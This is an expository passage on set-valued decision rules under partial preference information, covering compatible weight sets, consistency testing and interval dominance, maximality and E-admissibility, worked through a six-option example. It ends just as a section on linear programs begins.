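# Set-valued decision rules for choosing among options under partial preference information

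## What partial preferences are and why a rule may return several options

A set-valued decision rule takes a list of options and returns one or more of them. Such rules help decision makers who can state some of their preferences but not enough to determine a single best option. For example, a council buying buses may know only that safety matters at least half as much as price and at most twice as much. Economists call this partial preference information. It is consistent with more than one value function, which is a formula that turns an option's scores into one number. A set-valued rule returns every bus that the council's statements do not rule out. If several remain, the council has to choose among them by some other means.

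The usual alternative is complete aggregation, which combines all the criteria into one number per option and so always produces a complete ranking. It requires an exact weight for each criterion, and someone has to supply these weights even when nobody knows them.

### Scores, weights and six options

An option is any one of the things the decision maker can choose. A criterion is a respect in which she judges them, such as safety or speed, and every option has a score on every criterion, higher being better. The commonest way to combine scores is the weighted sum: multiply each score by the weight of its criterion and add the results. Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking, so by convention they add up to one, and with two criteria a single number w fixes both. An option with scores s₁ and s₂ then has the value

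V(w) = w·s₁ + (1 − w)·s₂.

A weight sets an exchange rate between criteria. At w = 1/2, one unit on the first criterion is worth one unit on the second, and at w = 2/3 it is worth two. The meaning of a weight therefore depends on the units of the scores. For example, switching speed from metres per second to kilometres per hour requires a smaller weight on speed to represent the same preferences.

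Each of the six options below has scores on two criteria, such as safety and speed. The scores come from *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2018, first published in 2007), where they are the payoffs of six bets on a coin. The last three columns give the weighted sum of the two scores at three different weights.

| Option | First criterion | Second criterion | Value at weight w | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
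|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4w | 1.20 | 2.00 | **2.80** |
| B | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4w | **2.80** | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 + w | 2.30 | **2.50** | 2.70 |
| D | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5w | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| E | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| F | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4w − 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.90 | 2.78 |

An option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Nobody who cares about the criteria has a reason to pick a dominated option, whatever the weights, so this test can be applied before any weights are specified. Here the scores alone rule out no option. The order from best to worst is F, A, C, E, D, B on the first criterion and exactly the reverse on the second, so in each of the fifteen pairs, the option that is better on one criterion is worse on the other.

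The best option depends on the weight w. Suppose the decision maker knows only that w lies between 0.28 and 0.70, the range that Troffaes gives for the chance of heads. Within this range, B is best below 2/5, C between 2/5 and 2/3, and A above 2/3, and Troffaes concludes that the optimum under one arbitrarily chosen value is not robust. All the weights that agree with every preference statement made so far form the compatible set, here the interval from 0.28 to 0.70. Because different weights in this set make different options best, a rule that reflects this faithfully has to return more than one option. The best-known set-valued rules (interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility) differ in what they require across the whole compatible set before rejecting an option.

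### Three reasons for leaving two options unranked

Suppose the decision maker will not say which of A and B is better. She may be indifferent because her weight w is exactly 1/2, which makes both options worth 2.00 to her. Or she may have a preference that nobody has yet elicited. If her weight is 0.6, then A is worth 2.4 to her and B only 1.6, but an analyst who knows only that w lies between 0.28 and 0.70 cannot tell which she prefers. Or the two criteria may conflict. She cares about both but has no rate of exchange between them more exact than that range, and she might not arrive at one however long she thought.

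A small improvement to one option distinguishes indifference from incomparability, in which neither option is preferred and yet they are not equally good. If A's first score rises from 4 to 4.1, the indifferent person must prefer A, which is now worth 2.05 to her against B's 2.00. Someone whose weight could lie anywhere between 0.28 and 0.70 still cannot rank the pair, because the improved A is worth about 1.15 against B's 2.88 at the low end and 2.87 against 1.20 at the high end. Treating incomparability as equality leads to a contradiction, since A and the improved A would both equal B, and therefore each other, but the improved A is better.

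Calculations on the compatible set cannot separate missing information from real conflict between criteria, because both leave the same set. The difference still affects what to do next. If the person has a settled preference that is not yet known, another question may uncover it, but if the criteria conflict, forcing an answer records a preference that the person does not have.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) study machine-learning systems that learn what to do from people's comparisons of two recorded runs. They allow the person four answers: the first run is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or the two are incomparable. Following earlier work in decision theory, they give two kinds of cause for the last answer. The first is incomplete data, an ambiguous question or some irrationality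 in the person. The second is an inherent conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in autonomous driving. They note that practical systems do not distinguish between these causes and discard the comparison. Drago and colleagues model only the conflict, and treat an "incomparable" answer as a signal of where the objectives conflict. That seems right when the conflict is real, but the answer alone does not show its cause, so anyone applying their model needs some independent reason to think that the people labelling understood the question.

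### The completeness axiom and its critics

Much of decision theory rules out incomparability by assuming completeness, which means that for any two options x and y, the decision maker holds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both (in which case she is indifferent). The best-known use of this assumption is in the expected utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from their 1944 book on game theory. The theorem is about lotteries, which yield prizes with given probabilities. Suppose that preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive, that they do not change when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one in the same proportion (independence), and that they do not suddenly reverse in the limit (continuity). Then there is a single utility function for which the decision maker always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

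Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves granted that one may doubt completeness, the assumption that a person can always decide between two alternatives. They wrote that a theory without this assumption would still be possible, with "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they thought it would be more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not pursue it. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Manolo, 2002), the pseudonymous preprint of a paper by three economists, quotes the passage.

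The mathematician Robert Aumann took the doubt further. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory parallel to theirs that does without the assumption. Completeness struck him as the most questionable of the axioms: false as a description of people, which one could say of the others too, but also hard to accept as a standard for how a rational person ought to be. His replacement was a single utility function that works in one direction only. If the decision maker prefers p to q, then p has the higher expected utility. The converse fails, so a higher number may reflect a preference or may reflect nothing at all. (Part of the theory needed repair. In a correction, Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, withdrew one theorem as it stood and listed conditions under which it holds. One of them is that finitely many linear functions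 define the preference order, as they do in the six-option example, where V is linear in w and comparisons at the two ends of the interval settle everything between.)

Manolo adds a reason for incomplete preferences that does not depend on anyone's psychology. The "decision maker" is sometimes several people with different aims. A coalition may rank x above y only when all its members do, and its preferences are then incomplete even if every member's are complete. For the same reason, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, argue that completeness is often too demanding for practical purposes, citing climate policy and pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

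The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected the step from choosing to preferring, on which the obvious objection to partial preferences depends. The objection is that a person made to take A or B will take one, so if preferences are whatever choices reveal, completeness requires almost no further assumption. *Conflict and Social Agency* (Levi 1982) holds that an agent may rationally decide while the conflict in her values remains unresolved, and that her decision need not count as resolving it. In Levi's example, taken from Sartre, a son torn between his mother and the Free French can join the Resistance without having concluded that joining was best, all things considered.

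Levi's more exact case is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn holds 1 red ball, 89 white and 10 blue. In the first situation, a person chooses between a certain million dollars and a bet that pays nothing on red, one million on white and five million on blue. In the second, the choice is between a bet that pays one million on red or blue and a bet that pays five million on blue alone, and white pays nothing in either bet. The two situations differ only in what white pays, and within each situation white pays the same whichever option the person chooses. Someone who maximises expected utility and takes the safer option in one situation should therefore take it in the other. Allais reported that prudent people mostly take the certain million in the first situation and the five-million bet in the second.

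In both situations, the ranking depends on whether the step from nothing to one million is worth more than ten times the step from one million to five. Levi supposes that the person has no settled view on this. Expected utility then does not rank the options in either situation, so she falls back on another criterion, such as comparing the worst outcomes and, if those tie, the second worst. Because she chose without a preference, she broke no law of preference. Levi concedes that strict Bayesians will reject this account and see an ordinary fallacy that training could correct. Whether the common answers are a mistake is still open to argument, but either way, an observed choice does not show that the chooser had a ranking.

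If preferences can be incomplete, something has to represent them, and one utility function cannot. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, used a vector of utilities, for preferences that are in a certain sense not too incomplete. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, whose preprint Manolo's is, did the same for lotteries. In their representation there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

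p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p under u. Preference is unanimity within the set. Where two members disagree about p and q, the lotteries are incomparable. They proved that when the space of prizes is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) such a set exists exactly when the preference, besides being transitive, satisfies independence and continuity. Dropping completeness therefore costs the theorem its single utility and leaves the rest standing. The set is also unique in a definite sense. One may rescale its members by positive factors, add constants to them or throw in mixtures of them, and the preference stays the same.

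In the example, U holds one value function for each w from 0.28 to 0.70. E beats D under all of them, with 2.35 against 2.30 at w = 0.28 and 2.35 against 1.25 at w = 0.70, so the decision maker prefers E to D although she does not know her weight. C and E are incomparable because E is worth more at w = 0.28 (2.35 against 2.28) and C is worth more at w = 0.70 (2.70 against 2.35). Manolo uses the same contrast to argue against Aumann's single utility, since maximising it leads to one undominated option, while working with the whole set U recovers all of them. Somebody who settles on w = 1/2 gets C, which is defensible, but the result does not show that A and B were defensible too.

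Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that, outside the setting of lotteries, the conditions for multi-utility representations are surprisingly weak, except where the set of utilities has to be finite. Candeal, in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, relates the finite case to the dimension of the ordering, a standard measure of how many rankings are needed to reproduce it. Drago and colleagues point out that finding the smallest number of utilities for a given finite ordering is computationally hard (NP-hard), which is one reason they assume that the number of criteria is known in advance.

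### Unknown probabilities and unknown weights

Set-valued rules were developed twice, under different names. One line began with statisticians and philosophers who doubted that evidence always justifies an exact probability. I. J. Good wrote on the subject in 1952, Levi wrote on it from the 1970s, and Peter Walley published the standard treatise in 1991. They replaced the single probability distribution with a set of distributions, called a credal set. In a simple example from Troffaes, someone choosing among six bets on a coin knows only that the probability of heads is between 28% and 70%.

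The other line of work comes from multi-criteria analysis, where the weights are unclear even though the probabilities may be known. In *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, Hazen (1986) studied a utility function that earlier preference statements determine only in part, with the weights (he calls them scaling constants) still unknown. He asked whether the statements are consistent, whether they imply that one outcome is preferred to another, and whether a given outcome is best under at least one utility function that fits them. He called the last property potential optimality and tried the method on a well-known study of where to site a nuclear plant. Martin Weber surveyed the field a year later.

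Levi had already connected indeterminate probabilities with conflicting values. In his view, either can leave an agent torn between two rankings, and she need not settle the matter before acting. Manolo notes the same parallel between using a single utility with a set of probabilities and using given probabilities with a set of utilities.

The algebra is the same for bets and for options scored on several criteria. A bet that pays s₁ on heads and s₂ on tails has the expected value p·s₁ + (1 − p)·s₂, where p is the probability of heads. If we write w for p, this is the weighted sum of an option with scores s₁ and s₂. With n states or n criteria, the expected value and the weighted sum both have the form q₁s₁ + … + qₙsₙ, where the q's are non-negative and add up to one. Any result that uses only those facts holds in both settings, with the q's read as probabilities in one and as weights in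 the other.

| Unknown probabilities | Unknown weights |
|---|---|
| State of the world (heads, tails) | Criterion (safety, speed) |
| Payoff in a state | Score on a criterion |
| Probability of a state | Weight of a criterion |
| Credal set | Compatible set |
| Better or equal in every state, better in one | Pareto dominance |
| E-admissibility | Potential optimality |

The translation between probabilities and weights has limits. Troffaes assumes that the choice of bet does not affect the coin. The corresponding assumption for weights is that the same ones apply to every option, which fails if a gain in speed is worth less on a vehicle that is already unsafe. Hazen also treats utilities that multiply the criteria instead of adding them, and these do not resemble an expected value. A bettor collects only the payoff for the side the coin lands on, whereas someone who picks option C gets both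 its 3 on the first criterion and its 2 on the second. An observer can also narrow the range for p by watching repeated tosses, but the only evidence for narrowing the range for w is what people say and choose.

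## Turning preference statements into a set of possible weights

A preference statement rules out the weights that contradict it. Suppose the decision maker prefers an option that scores 7.2 on the first criterion and 0 on the second, written (7.2, 0), to one that scores (0, 2.8). If the first criterion has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the options are worth 7.2w and 2.8(1 − w). Her preference therefore requires 7.2w > 2.8(1 − w), or w > 0.28. If she also prefers (0, 7) to (3, 0), then 7(1 − w) > 3w, so w < 0.70. Together, the two preferences restrict w to between 0.28 and 0.70. She does not have to name a weight, and the options she compares need not be available to her.

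### From a statement to a constraint

In general, preferring an option with scores x₁ and x₂ to one with scores y₁ and y₂ means that

w(x₁ − y₁) + (1 − w)(x₂ − y₂) > 0.

The scores are known numbers, so this is a linear constraint on the weight. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, list five forms of statement about weights, and all of them are linear too: one weight is at least as large as another, exceeds it by some amount, is at least some multiple of it, lies in an interval, or differs from a second weight by more than a third differs from a fourth. Two decades later, Wang (2024), in *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information*, works with much the same list. With two criteria and the six options A to F, typical statements have these consequences:

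| Kind of statement | Example | Consequence for w |
|---|---|---|
| Weight interval | The first weight is between 0.28 and 0.70 | 0.28 ≤ w ≤ 0.70 |
| Importance ranking | A unit on the first criterion counts at least as much as a unit on the second | w ≥ 0.5 |
| Ratio | It counts at least half as much and at most twice as much | 1/3 ≤ w ≤ 2/3 |
| Comparison of options | C is at least as good as E | w ≥ 0.35 |
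| Comparison of strength | E is better than D by at least as much as C is better than A | 0.482 ≤ w < 0.667 |

In the last row, E is worth 2.5w − 0.65 more than D, and C is worth 2 − 3w more than A. The first difference is at least as large as the second when 5.5w ≥ 2.65, or w ≥ 0.482. The speaker also assumes that C is better than A, which requires w < 2/3. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* (Figueira, Greco and Słowiński, 2007) added statements of this type to an existing method because people often volunteer them. The statements can be about whole options or a single criterion, and each one can shrink the compatible set further.

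A few natural statements do not fit this pattern. One example, with three criteria, is the statement that either the first or the second is the most important. The weights (0.50, 0.05, 0.45) and (0.05, 0.50, 0.45) both agree with it, but their average, (0.275, 0.275, 0.45), makes the third criterion the most important. The compatible set is therefore not convex, meaning that a point between two of its members can lie outside it. In *Rank-based information in multi-attribute decision and efficiency analysis*, Punkka (2012) handles such sets by adding yes-or-no variables to the optimisation, which makes the computation harder but still feasible.

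The two sample comparisons exclude the weights 0.28 and 0.70, because at each of them the person would be indifferent between two options that she has ranked. Analysts usually include these endpoints anyway because they use linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints and require a set that contains its boundary. Without the endpoint 0.70, for example, option A's value of 4w could get arbitrarily close to 2.80 but would have no maximum. Including the endpoints changes no strict ranking here because no two of the six options tie at exactly 0.28 or 0.70. Where a tie at the boundary would matter, the analyst can require a small margin ε and write 7.2w ≥ 2.8(1 − w) + ε.

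People find some of these statements much easier to give than others. A weight in a weighted sum is a rate of substitution. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024) point out in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* that stating weights directly means giving a rate for every pair of criteria, and that each rate must stay constant across both scales. They add that a 1967 survey already counted twenty-four methods for estimating additive utilities, and they take this as a sign of how hard it is to state weights directly. Punkka cites several studies that suggest decision makers would rather give rankings than numbers. Group members who disagree about the numbers may also agree on a ranking. But rankings alone often leave a large set of compatible weights, so decision makers may need to give some numerical statements too.

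### Why "more important" needs a range

The statement "the first criterion is more important" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the range of each scale. In the usual convention, which Punkka sets out, the analyst picks a low and a high level on each criterion and rescales the scores so that these levels become 0 and 1. A criterion's weight then reflects the value of moving from its low level to its high level.

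Suppose someone's weight per unit is w = 0.4 on the first criterion and 0.6 on the second. Across the six options, the first score runs from 0 to 4.1 and the second from −0.3 to 4. Moving over the whole range is worth 0.4 × 4.1 = 1.64 on the first criterion and 0.6 × 4.3 = 2.58 on the second, so the second is more important. If only C, D and E are available, her preferences stay the same, but the ranges shrink to 2.5 and 1. Moving over them is now worth 1.00 and 0.60, so the first criterion is more important.

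"The first criterion is at least as important" means w ≥ 0.5 if importance is judged per unit, w ≥ 0.512 if it is judged over the range of all six options, and w ≥ 0.286 if it is judged over the range of C, D and E. An analyst who uses the wrong constraint may exclude the person's actual weight without any sign of the error. It is safer to ask whether she would rather have the best first score with the worst second score, or the reverse. Over the range of all six options, this is the choice between F and B.

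### What follows from every compatible weight

The analyst can now work out what the constraints imply about pairs of options that nobody has compared. Salo and Hämäläinen use "preference programming" for methods that represent partial information by a set of feasible weights and then derive dominance relations and recommendations from it. Many of these methods also show the decision maker interim results so that she can judge whether to say more. The scores can be uncertain too, and each option then has its own set of feasible scores. Salo and Hämäläinen call partial information incomplete rather than imprecise, since the bounds 0.28 and 0.70 are exact numbers and only further statements are missing.

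The main attraction of using a set of possible weights is that the decision maker may be able to stop before all the exact weights have been elicited. This doesn't always save effort, though. Salo and Hämäläinen note that an interval takes two numbers where a point estimate takes one, and that dominance is unlikely to identify a single best option when the set of feasible weights is large.

Robust ordinal regression starts from comparisons of sample options. An older method called UTA, from 1982, used a linear program to find one value function that reproduced the comparisons. Usually many others would have reproduced them equally well while ranking the remaining options differently. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, kept all of them and defined two relations:

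- x is necessarily at least as good as y if U(x) ≥ U(y) for every compatible value function U.
- x is possibly at least as good as y if U(x) ≥ U(y) for at least one compatible value function U.

Before anyone states a preference, the necessary relation contains only the pairs that can be ranked from the scores alone, as in Pareto dominance. Each new comparison can add pairs to the necessary relation and remove pairs from the possible relation, so the two converge.

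To test whether E is necessarily at least as good as D, the analyst maximises D's advantage, 0.65 − 2.5w, over the compatible set. The maximum is −0.05, at w = 0.28, so E is better than D at every compatible weight. Of the fifteen pairs of options, thirteen change order somewhere inside the compatible interval from 0.28 to 0.70. The only other pair with a fixed order is A and F, where A is better by between 0.02 and 0.188.

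Even those two results depend on the weighted sum. Greco and colleagues allow any additive value function, u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂), in which u₁ and u₂ never decrease but need not be straight lines. Under this wider class, the same two sample comparisons settle none of the fifteen pairs. For example, if u₁ is flat between 0.5 and 2.35, E's higher first score adds no value, and D is better because of its second score. If u₁ jumps between 4 and 4.1, F is better than A. The weighted sum rules out these shapes, so the two results came partly from the choice of formula and not from the person's answers alone.

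Analysts also disagree about what the compatible set contains. In the tradition that Punkka describes, the set includes the parameters of the person's true value function, and further statements narrow the set around those parameters. Hüllermeier and Słowiński instead describe multi-criteria decision aiding as a process in which people form preferences partly by seeing what their answers imply. The computations are the same on both views, but the second makes it easier to accept a revised answer, because the earlier one need not have been a mistake if the person's preferences were still forming.

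### Ranking options and ranking differences

Some statements compare whole options rather than individual criteria. A person may know that she prefers job A to job B, and more strongly than she prefers B to C, without being able to break these judgements down into scores. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, record such judgements in a preference system, which consists of a set of options, a partial ranking R₁ of the options, and a partial ranking R₂ of the differences between options that R₁ orders.

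A preference system is consistent if there is a function u that gives each option a number between 0 and 1 and respects both rankings. If R₁ ranks a at least as high as b, then u(a) ≥ u(b), with equality only when the person is indifferent between them. If R₂ ranks the step from b to a at least as high as the step from d to c, then u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d), with equality only when the person is indifferent between the two steps. Jansen and colleagues expect R₂ to be much sparser than R₁, because choices reveal R₁ directly, while learning R₂ requires hypothetical questions. They suggest asking someone who has objects a and b whether she would rather swap a for c or b for d.

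A preference system can be consistent even when no weighted sum of the two scores represents it. Suppose that the decision maker prefers C to E and E to D, and that the step from E to C matters more to her than the step from D to E. The numbers u(C) = 1, u(E) = 1/3 and u(D) = 0 fit these judgements, so they are consistent. But preferring C to E requires w > 0.35, and the comparison of steps requires w − 0.35 > 2.5w − 0.65, or w < 0.2, so no weight satisfies both.

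The drawback of this freedom is that a preference system supports few conclusions about options that nobody has mentioned. Each option has its own number, so statements about C, D and E imply nothing about A. In a weighted sum, the values of all options depend on the same few weights, so statements about some options also provide information about others.

Jansen and colleagues also introduce a threshold δ, the smallest difference in u that matters to the person. Without it, one option might rank above another because of differences too small for her to notice. They concede that δ is hard to elicit when the rankings are partial, and propose trying several values and then asking her whether ignoring differences of that size is acceptable.

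### Testing for conflict

All these methods need at least one value function that agrees with every statement. Hüllermeier and Słowiński and Jansen and colleagues give essentially the same test: require every strict preference to hold by a margin ε and make ε as large as possible. For the two sample comparisons, the linear program is

maximise ε subject to 10w − 2.8 ≥ ε, 7 − 10w ≥ ε and 0 ≤ w ≤ 1.

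The solution is ε = 2.1 at w = 0.49. Because ε is positive, the statements are consistent. Suppose the decision maker adds that she prefers F to A. This gives a third constraint, 0.4w − 0.3 ≥ ε, and the best attainable ε drops to about −0.019, so no weight satisfies all three statements. The size of ε doesn't reliably show how serious the conflict is, because it also depends on how far apart the compared options are. Here ε is only slightly negative, but F is preferred to A only when w is above 0.75, well outside the interval.

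One response is to withdraw a statement. Dropping the preference for F over A restores the interval from 0.28 to 0.70. Dropping the preference for (0, 7) over (3, 0) instead gives 0.75 to 1, which does not overlap with the first interval. An algorithm that removes as few statements as possible cannot choose between these two repairs, since each removes one. Salo and Hämäläinen warn that automatic removal may discard the statement the person is most confident in. They also think that withdrawals damage trust in the analysis, because an error in one answer suggests that others may be wrong too.

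Alternatively, the analyst can keep all the statements, add an error term to each constraint and minimise the total error. In the example, the minimum is at w = 0.70, where the preference for F over A fails by 0.02 and the other two constraints hold, the preference for (0, 7) over (3, 0) with equality. Satisfying the preference for F over A would violate the preference for (0, 7) over (3, 0) by 0.5. So the method violates the statement about F and A merely because those two options have similar scores, even if the person is surer of it than of any other statement. Rescaling the statements before minimising would change the outcome, so someone has to justify the scaling.

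The analyst can also treat the answers as noisy and fit a probabilistic model, in which a conflicting answer makes some weights less likely without ruling them out. This suits large datasets, since three answers from one person are too few to estimate how often she errs. Hüllermeier and Słowiński contrast machine learning, where preference data are plentiful and noisy, with decision aiding, where the data are sparse but cleaner.

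The analyst can often prevent the conflict by showing the person what her earlier answers imply before she gives the next one, which Salo and Hämäläinen call consistency preservation. Here she would learn that A already beats F, and could object at once if that seems wrong. This takes more computation between questions, and if she does object, somebody still has to find out which earlier answer to change. With only a few statements, asking her about the conflict seems better than any automatic repair, because she can say whether she made a mistake or the formula misrepresents her.

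### A small set from the wrong model

A consistent set of statements can still come from someone whose preferences do not fit the model. Suppose the decision maker cares about balance, so that an option's value to her is the average of its first score, its second score and the lower of the two. Her criteria interact, because improving the lower score counts for more than improving the higher one. By this formula, E is worth 2.35 to her, C 2.33, A, B and D 1.33 each, and F 1.17.

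She truthfully answers that she prefers (7.2, 0) to (0, 2.8), (0, 7) to (3, 0), and E to C. If the analyst assumes a weighted sum, these answers imply w > 0.28, w < 0.70 and w < 0.35. They pass the consistency test, and the third narrows the compatible set from a width of 0.42 to 0.07. Throughout this smaller set, B is the best of the six options, with a value between 2.60 and 2.88, while no other option exceeds 2.35. Yet she values B little more than half as much as E. Agreement within the set doesn't guard against this error, because every weight in it is applied in a weighted sum, which is the wrong form for her preferences. Asking her to compare B with E would expose the problem, since her answer requires w > 0.41, which no weight in the set satisfies. But an analyst who trusted the narrow interval would see no reason to ask.

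When an additive model cannot reproduce the answers, the options Hüllermeier and Słowiński list include revising the answers, accepting some error, and switching to a richer model. One richer model is the Choquet integral, which requires scores on a common scale. The balance formula above is a simple case of it. Another model adds bonus and penalty terms for particular pairs of criteria and does not need a common scale. In practice, this model is so flexible that Hüllermeier and Słowiński advise allowing interactions for only a few pairs.

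In *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022) use the preference statements to determine how complex the model has to be. Each option is a combination of yes-or-no features, and its value is a sum of parameters, one for each feature it has and possibly some for combinations of those features. Their algorithm tests a proposed list of parameters with a linear program that minimises total slack. If the minimum is above zero, the dual program (a companion problem with the same optimal value) identifies a group of statements that cannot all hold under that list. The algorithm then tries adding parameters for combinations of features that would resolve the conflict.

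Among the models that fit, Gilbert and colleagues prefer those whose largest combination has the fewest features, and among these, the ones with the fewest parameters. Several models may tie as simplest, and they aim to predict a preference only if all of these models support it. For practical reasons, they pool the parameters of the tied models into one larger model and predict a preference only if every compatible function in it supports that preference. They prove that each of the simplest models implies every preference predicted this way, although the pooled model may give no prediction where the simplest ones agree.

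In one of their examples, four features are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but having the first three together costs 10. Suppose the person has said that the first feature alone is better than nothing, that the second alone is better than nothing, and that the third alone is better than the first three together. No additive model fits these statements. Adding a parameter for any one of the three pairs among the first three features is enough, so there are three equally simple models. Are the first two features together better than the first alone? The model with a penalty on that pair implies that they are worse, and the other two models imply that they are better. The method therefore makes no prediction, whereas a program that settled on one fitting function would have given an answer that might be wrong. (The correct answer is that they are better, by 3 to 1.)

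This caution applies only when the answers contradict the simpler model. If the person had given only the first two statements, the simplest fitting model would be additive. The method would then be as wrong as the analyst who recommended B, because it would predict that the first three features together are better than the third alone.

Gilbert and colleagues tested the cautious method on simulated people, using five features. They compared it with a support vector machine (a standard classification algorithm) and a linear program that uses a single fitting function. Each simulated person sorted up to 25 options into 12 ranked tiers, and each method then predicted preferences between pairs drawn from ten random options. The cautious method made fewer predictions than either of the others, but a larger share were correct. After 25 options, its advantage in accuracy was larger when the features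 interacted strongly. The same pattern held in a second experiment, with nine tiers, where the methods also had to learn which features interact.

These results support the claimed trade-off, but only under favourable conditions. The simulated people never made mistakes, and five yes-or-no features allow only 32 different options, so a person who had sorted 25 had covered most of them. Accuracy estimates for the cautious method were very uncertain when it had seen few options, and its lead became clear only after about 15. The accuracy measure also somewhat favours abstention, because a prediction about two options in the same tier always counts as wrong.

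## Computing which options survive: interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility

Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility are rules for working out which options a compatible set rules out. All three compare the options' values across the set, but in different ways. The calculations below assume that a weighted sum fits the person's preferences.

### Three tests for rejecting an option

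Let W be the compatible set and V_x(w) the value of option x at weight w. The list of options is finite, and W is convex and contains its endpoints.

- Interval dominance rejects x if some option y has min V_y(w) > max V_x(w), where the minimum and the maximum each run over the whole of W.
- Maximality rejects x if some option y has V_y(w) > V_x(w) for every w in W.
- E-admissibility keeps x if there is a w in W at which V_x(w) ≥ V_y(w) for every option y, and otherwise rejects it.

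Because W contains its endpoints, the maximality condition is equivalent to min [V_y(w) − V_x(w)] > 0, which a computer can check.

The E in E-admissibility stands for "expectation", because the rule was first developed for problems with unknown probabilities. It is also called potential optimality, and *Potential nondominance in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Podinovskiy and Nelyubin, 2024) describes it as the common approach when a family of complete rankings represents the preferences. Machine-learning researchers also use maximality and E-admissibility. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists both among the principal ways of acting on a credal set, and *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) defines both for classifiers, where the options are the labels a program might give an image or text.

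Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, explain the difference between maximality and E-admissibility with a committee of experts, each of whom holds one member of the compatible set. An option is E-admissible if at least one expert ranks it first. It is maximal if, for each rival, at least one expert considers it at least as good, and that expert can differ from rival to rival. With only two options there is only one rival, so the two rules agree.

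### Why the surviving sets are nested

Every E-admissible option is maximal. If x is E-admissible, it is best at some weight w*. No rival is better than x at w*, so no rival is better than x at every weight, and x is therefore maximal.

Every maximal option survives interval dominance. To see this, suppose that interval dominance rejects x because of y. Then, at every weight w in W,

V_y(w) ≥ min V_y > max V_x ≥ V_x(w).

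So y is better than x at every weight, and maximality also rejects x. Troffaes proves both inclusions for credal sets in general. None of the three sets can be empty, because the best option at any weight in W is E-admissible and therefore passes all three tests.

The middle inequality shows why interval dominance rejects so few options. It compares y's value at the weight worst for y with x's value at the weight best for x, and these weights may differ. For example, an inferior copy of option A might score (3.9, −0.1) instead of (4, 0). A is better by 0.1 at every weight. But for w between 0.28 and 0.70, A's value runs from 1.12 to 2.80 and the copy's from 1.02 to 2.70. The intervals overlap almost completely, so interval dominance does not reject the copy, even though A Pareto-dominates it. Partly for this reason, Troffaes removes all Pareto-dominated options before applying any of the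 rules.

### The six options for weights from 0.28 to 0.70

| Option | Lowest value | Highest value | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.12 | 2.80 | kept | kept | kept |
| B | 1.20 | 2.88 | kept | kept | kept |
| C | 2.28 | 2.70 | kept | kept | kept |
| D | 1.25 | 2.30 | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| E | 2.35 | 2.35 | kept | kept | rejected |
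| F | 0.93 | 2.78 | kept | rejected | rejected |

E's lowest value is 2.35, the highest minimum of any option. D's value never exceeds 2.30, so interval dominance rejects it. A, B, C and F are each worth more than 2.35 at some compatible weight, so they survive along with E.

Maximality also rejects F, because A is better than F at every compatible weight. Interval dominance keeps F, because A's lowest value, 1.12, is far below F's highest, 2.78.

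E-admissibility rejects E as well, since only B, C and A are ever best. A simple argument shows why E never is. Take 20% of B's scores and 80% of C's, which comes to 2.4 on both criteria. The same mixture of their values, 0.2V_B(w) + 0.8V_C(w), is then 2.40 at every weight, so at least one of B and C must always be worth 2.40 or more. E is worth only 2.35. (Troffaes uses this mixture as an argument for preferring E-admissibility to maximality.)

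Maximality keeps E and rejects F, even though F comes closer to being best. F falls only 0.02 short of A at w = 0.70, whereas E's smallest shortfall is 0.05, against B and C at w = 0.4. Maximality rejects F because the same rival beats it at every weight. No single rival does this to E, which loses to B at low weights and to C or A at higher ones. Maximality is therefore not just a more lenient version of E-admissibility that keeps options close to being best.

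Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between E-admissibility and maximality. It keeps an option if, for each rival, there is a compatible weight at which the option is at least as good, and these weights differ from one another by no more than a chosen amount ε. The rule is the same as E-admissibility at ε = 0 and the same as maximality when ε is large enough. Option E is at least as good as C only when w ≤ 0.35, and at least as good as B only when w ≥ 0.4125, so the weights used for these two rivals must differ by at least 0.0625 on each of the two criteria. The rule adds these differences, so it keeps E once ε reaches 0.125. It rejects F at every ε because no compatible weight makes F as good as A. The test takes one linear program per option, with a separate copy of the weights for each rival.

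### The linear programs

For a weighted sum, each of the three tests needs only linear programs. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) describes the procedures for sets of probabilities, and they apply unchanged to weights.

For interval dominance:

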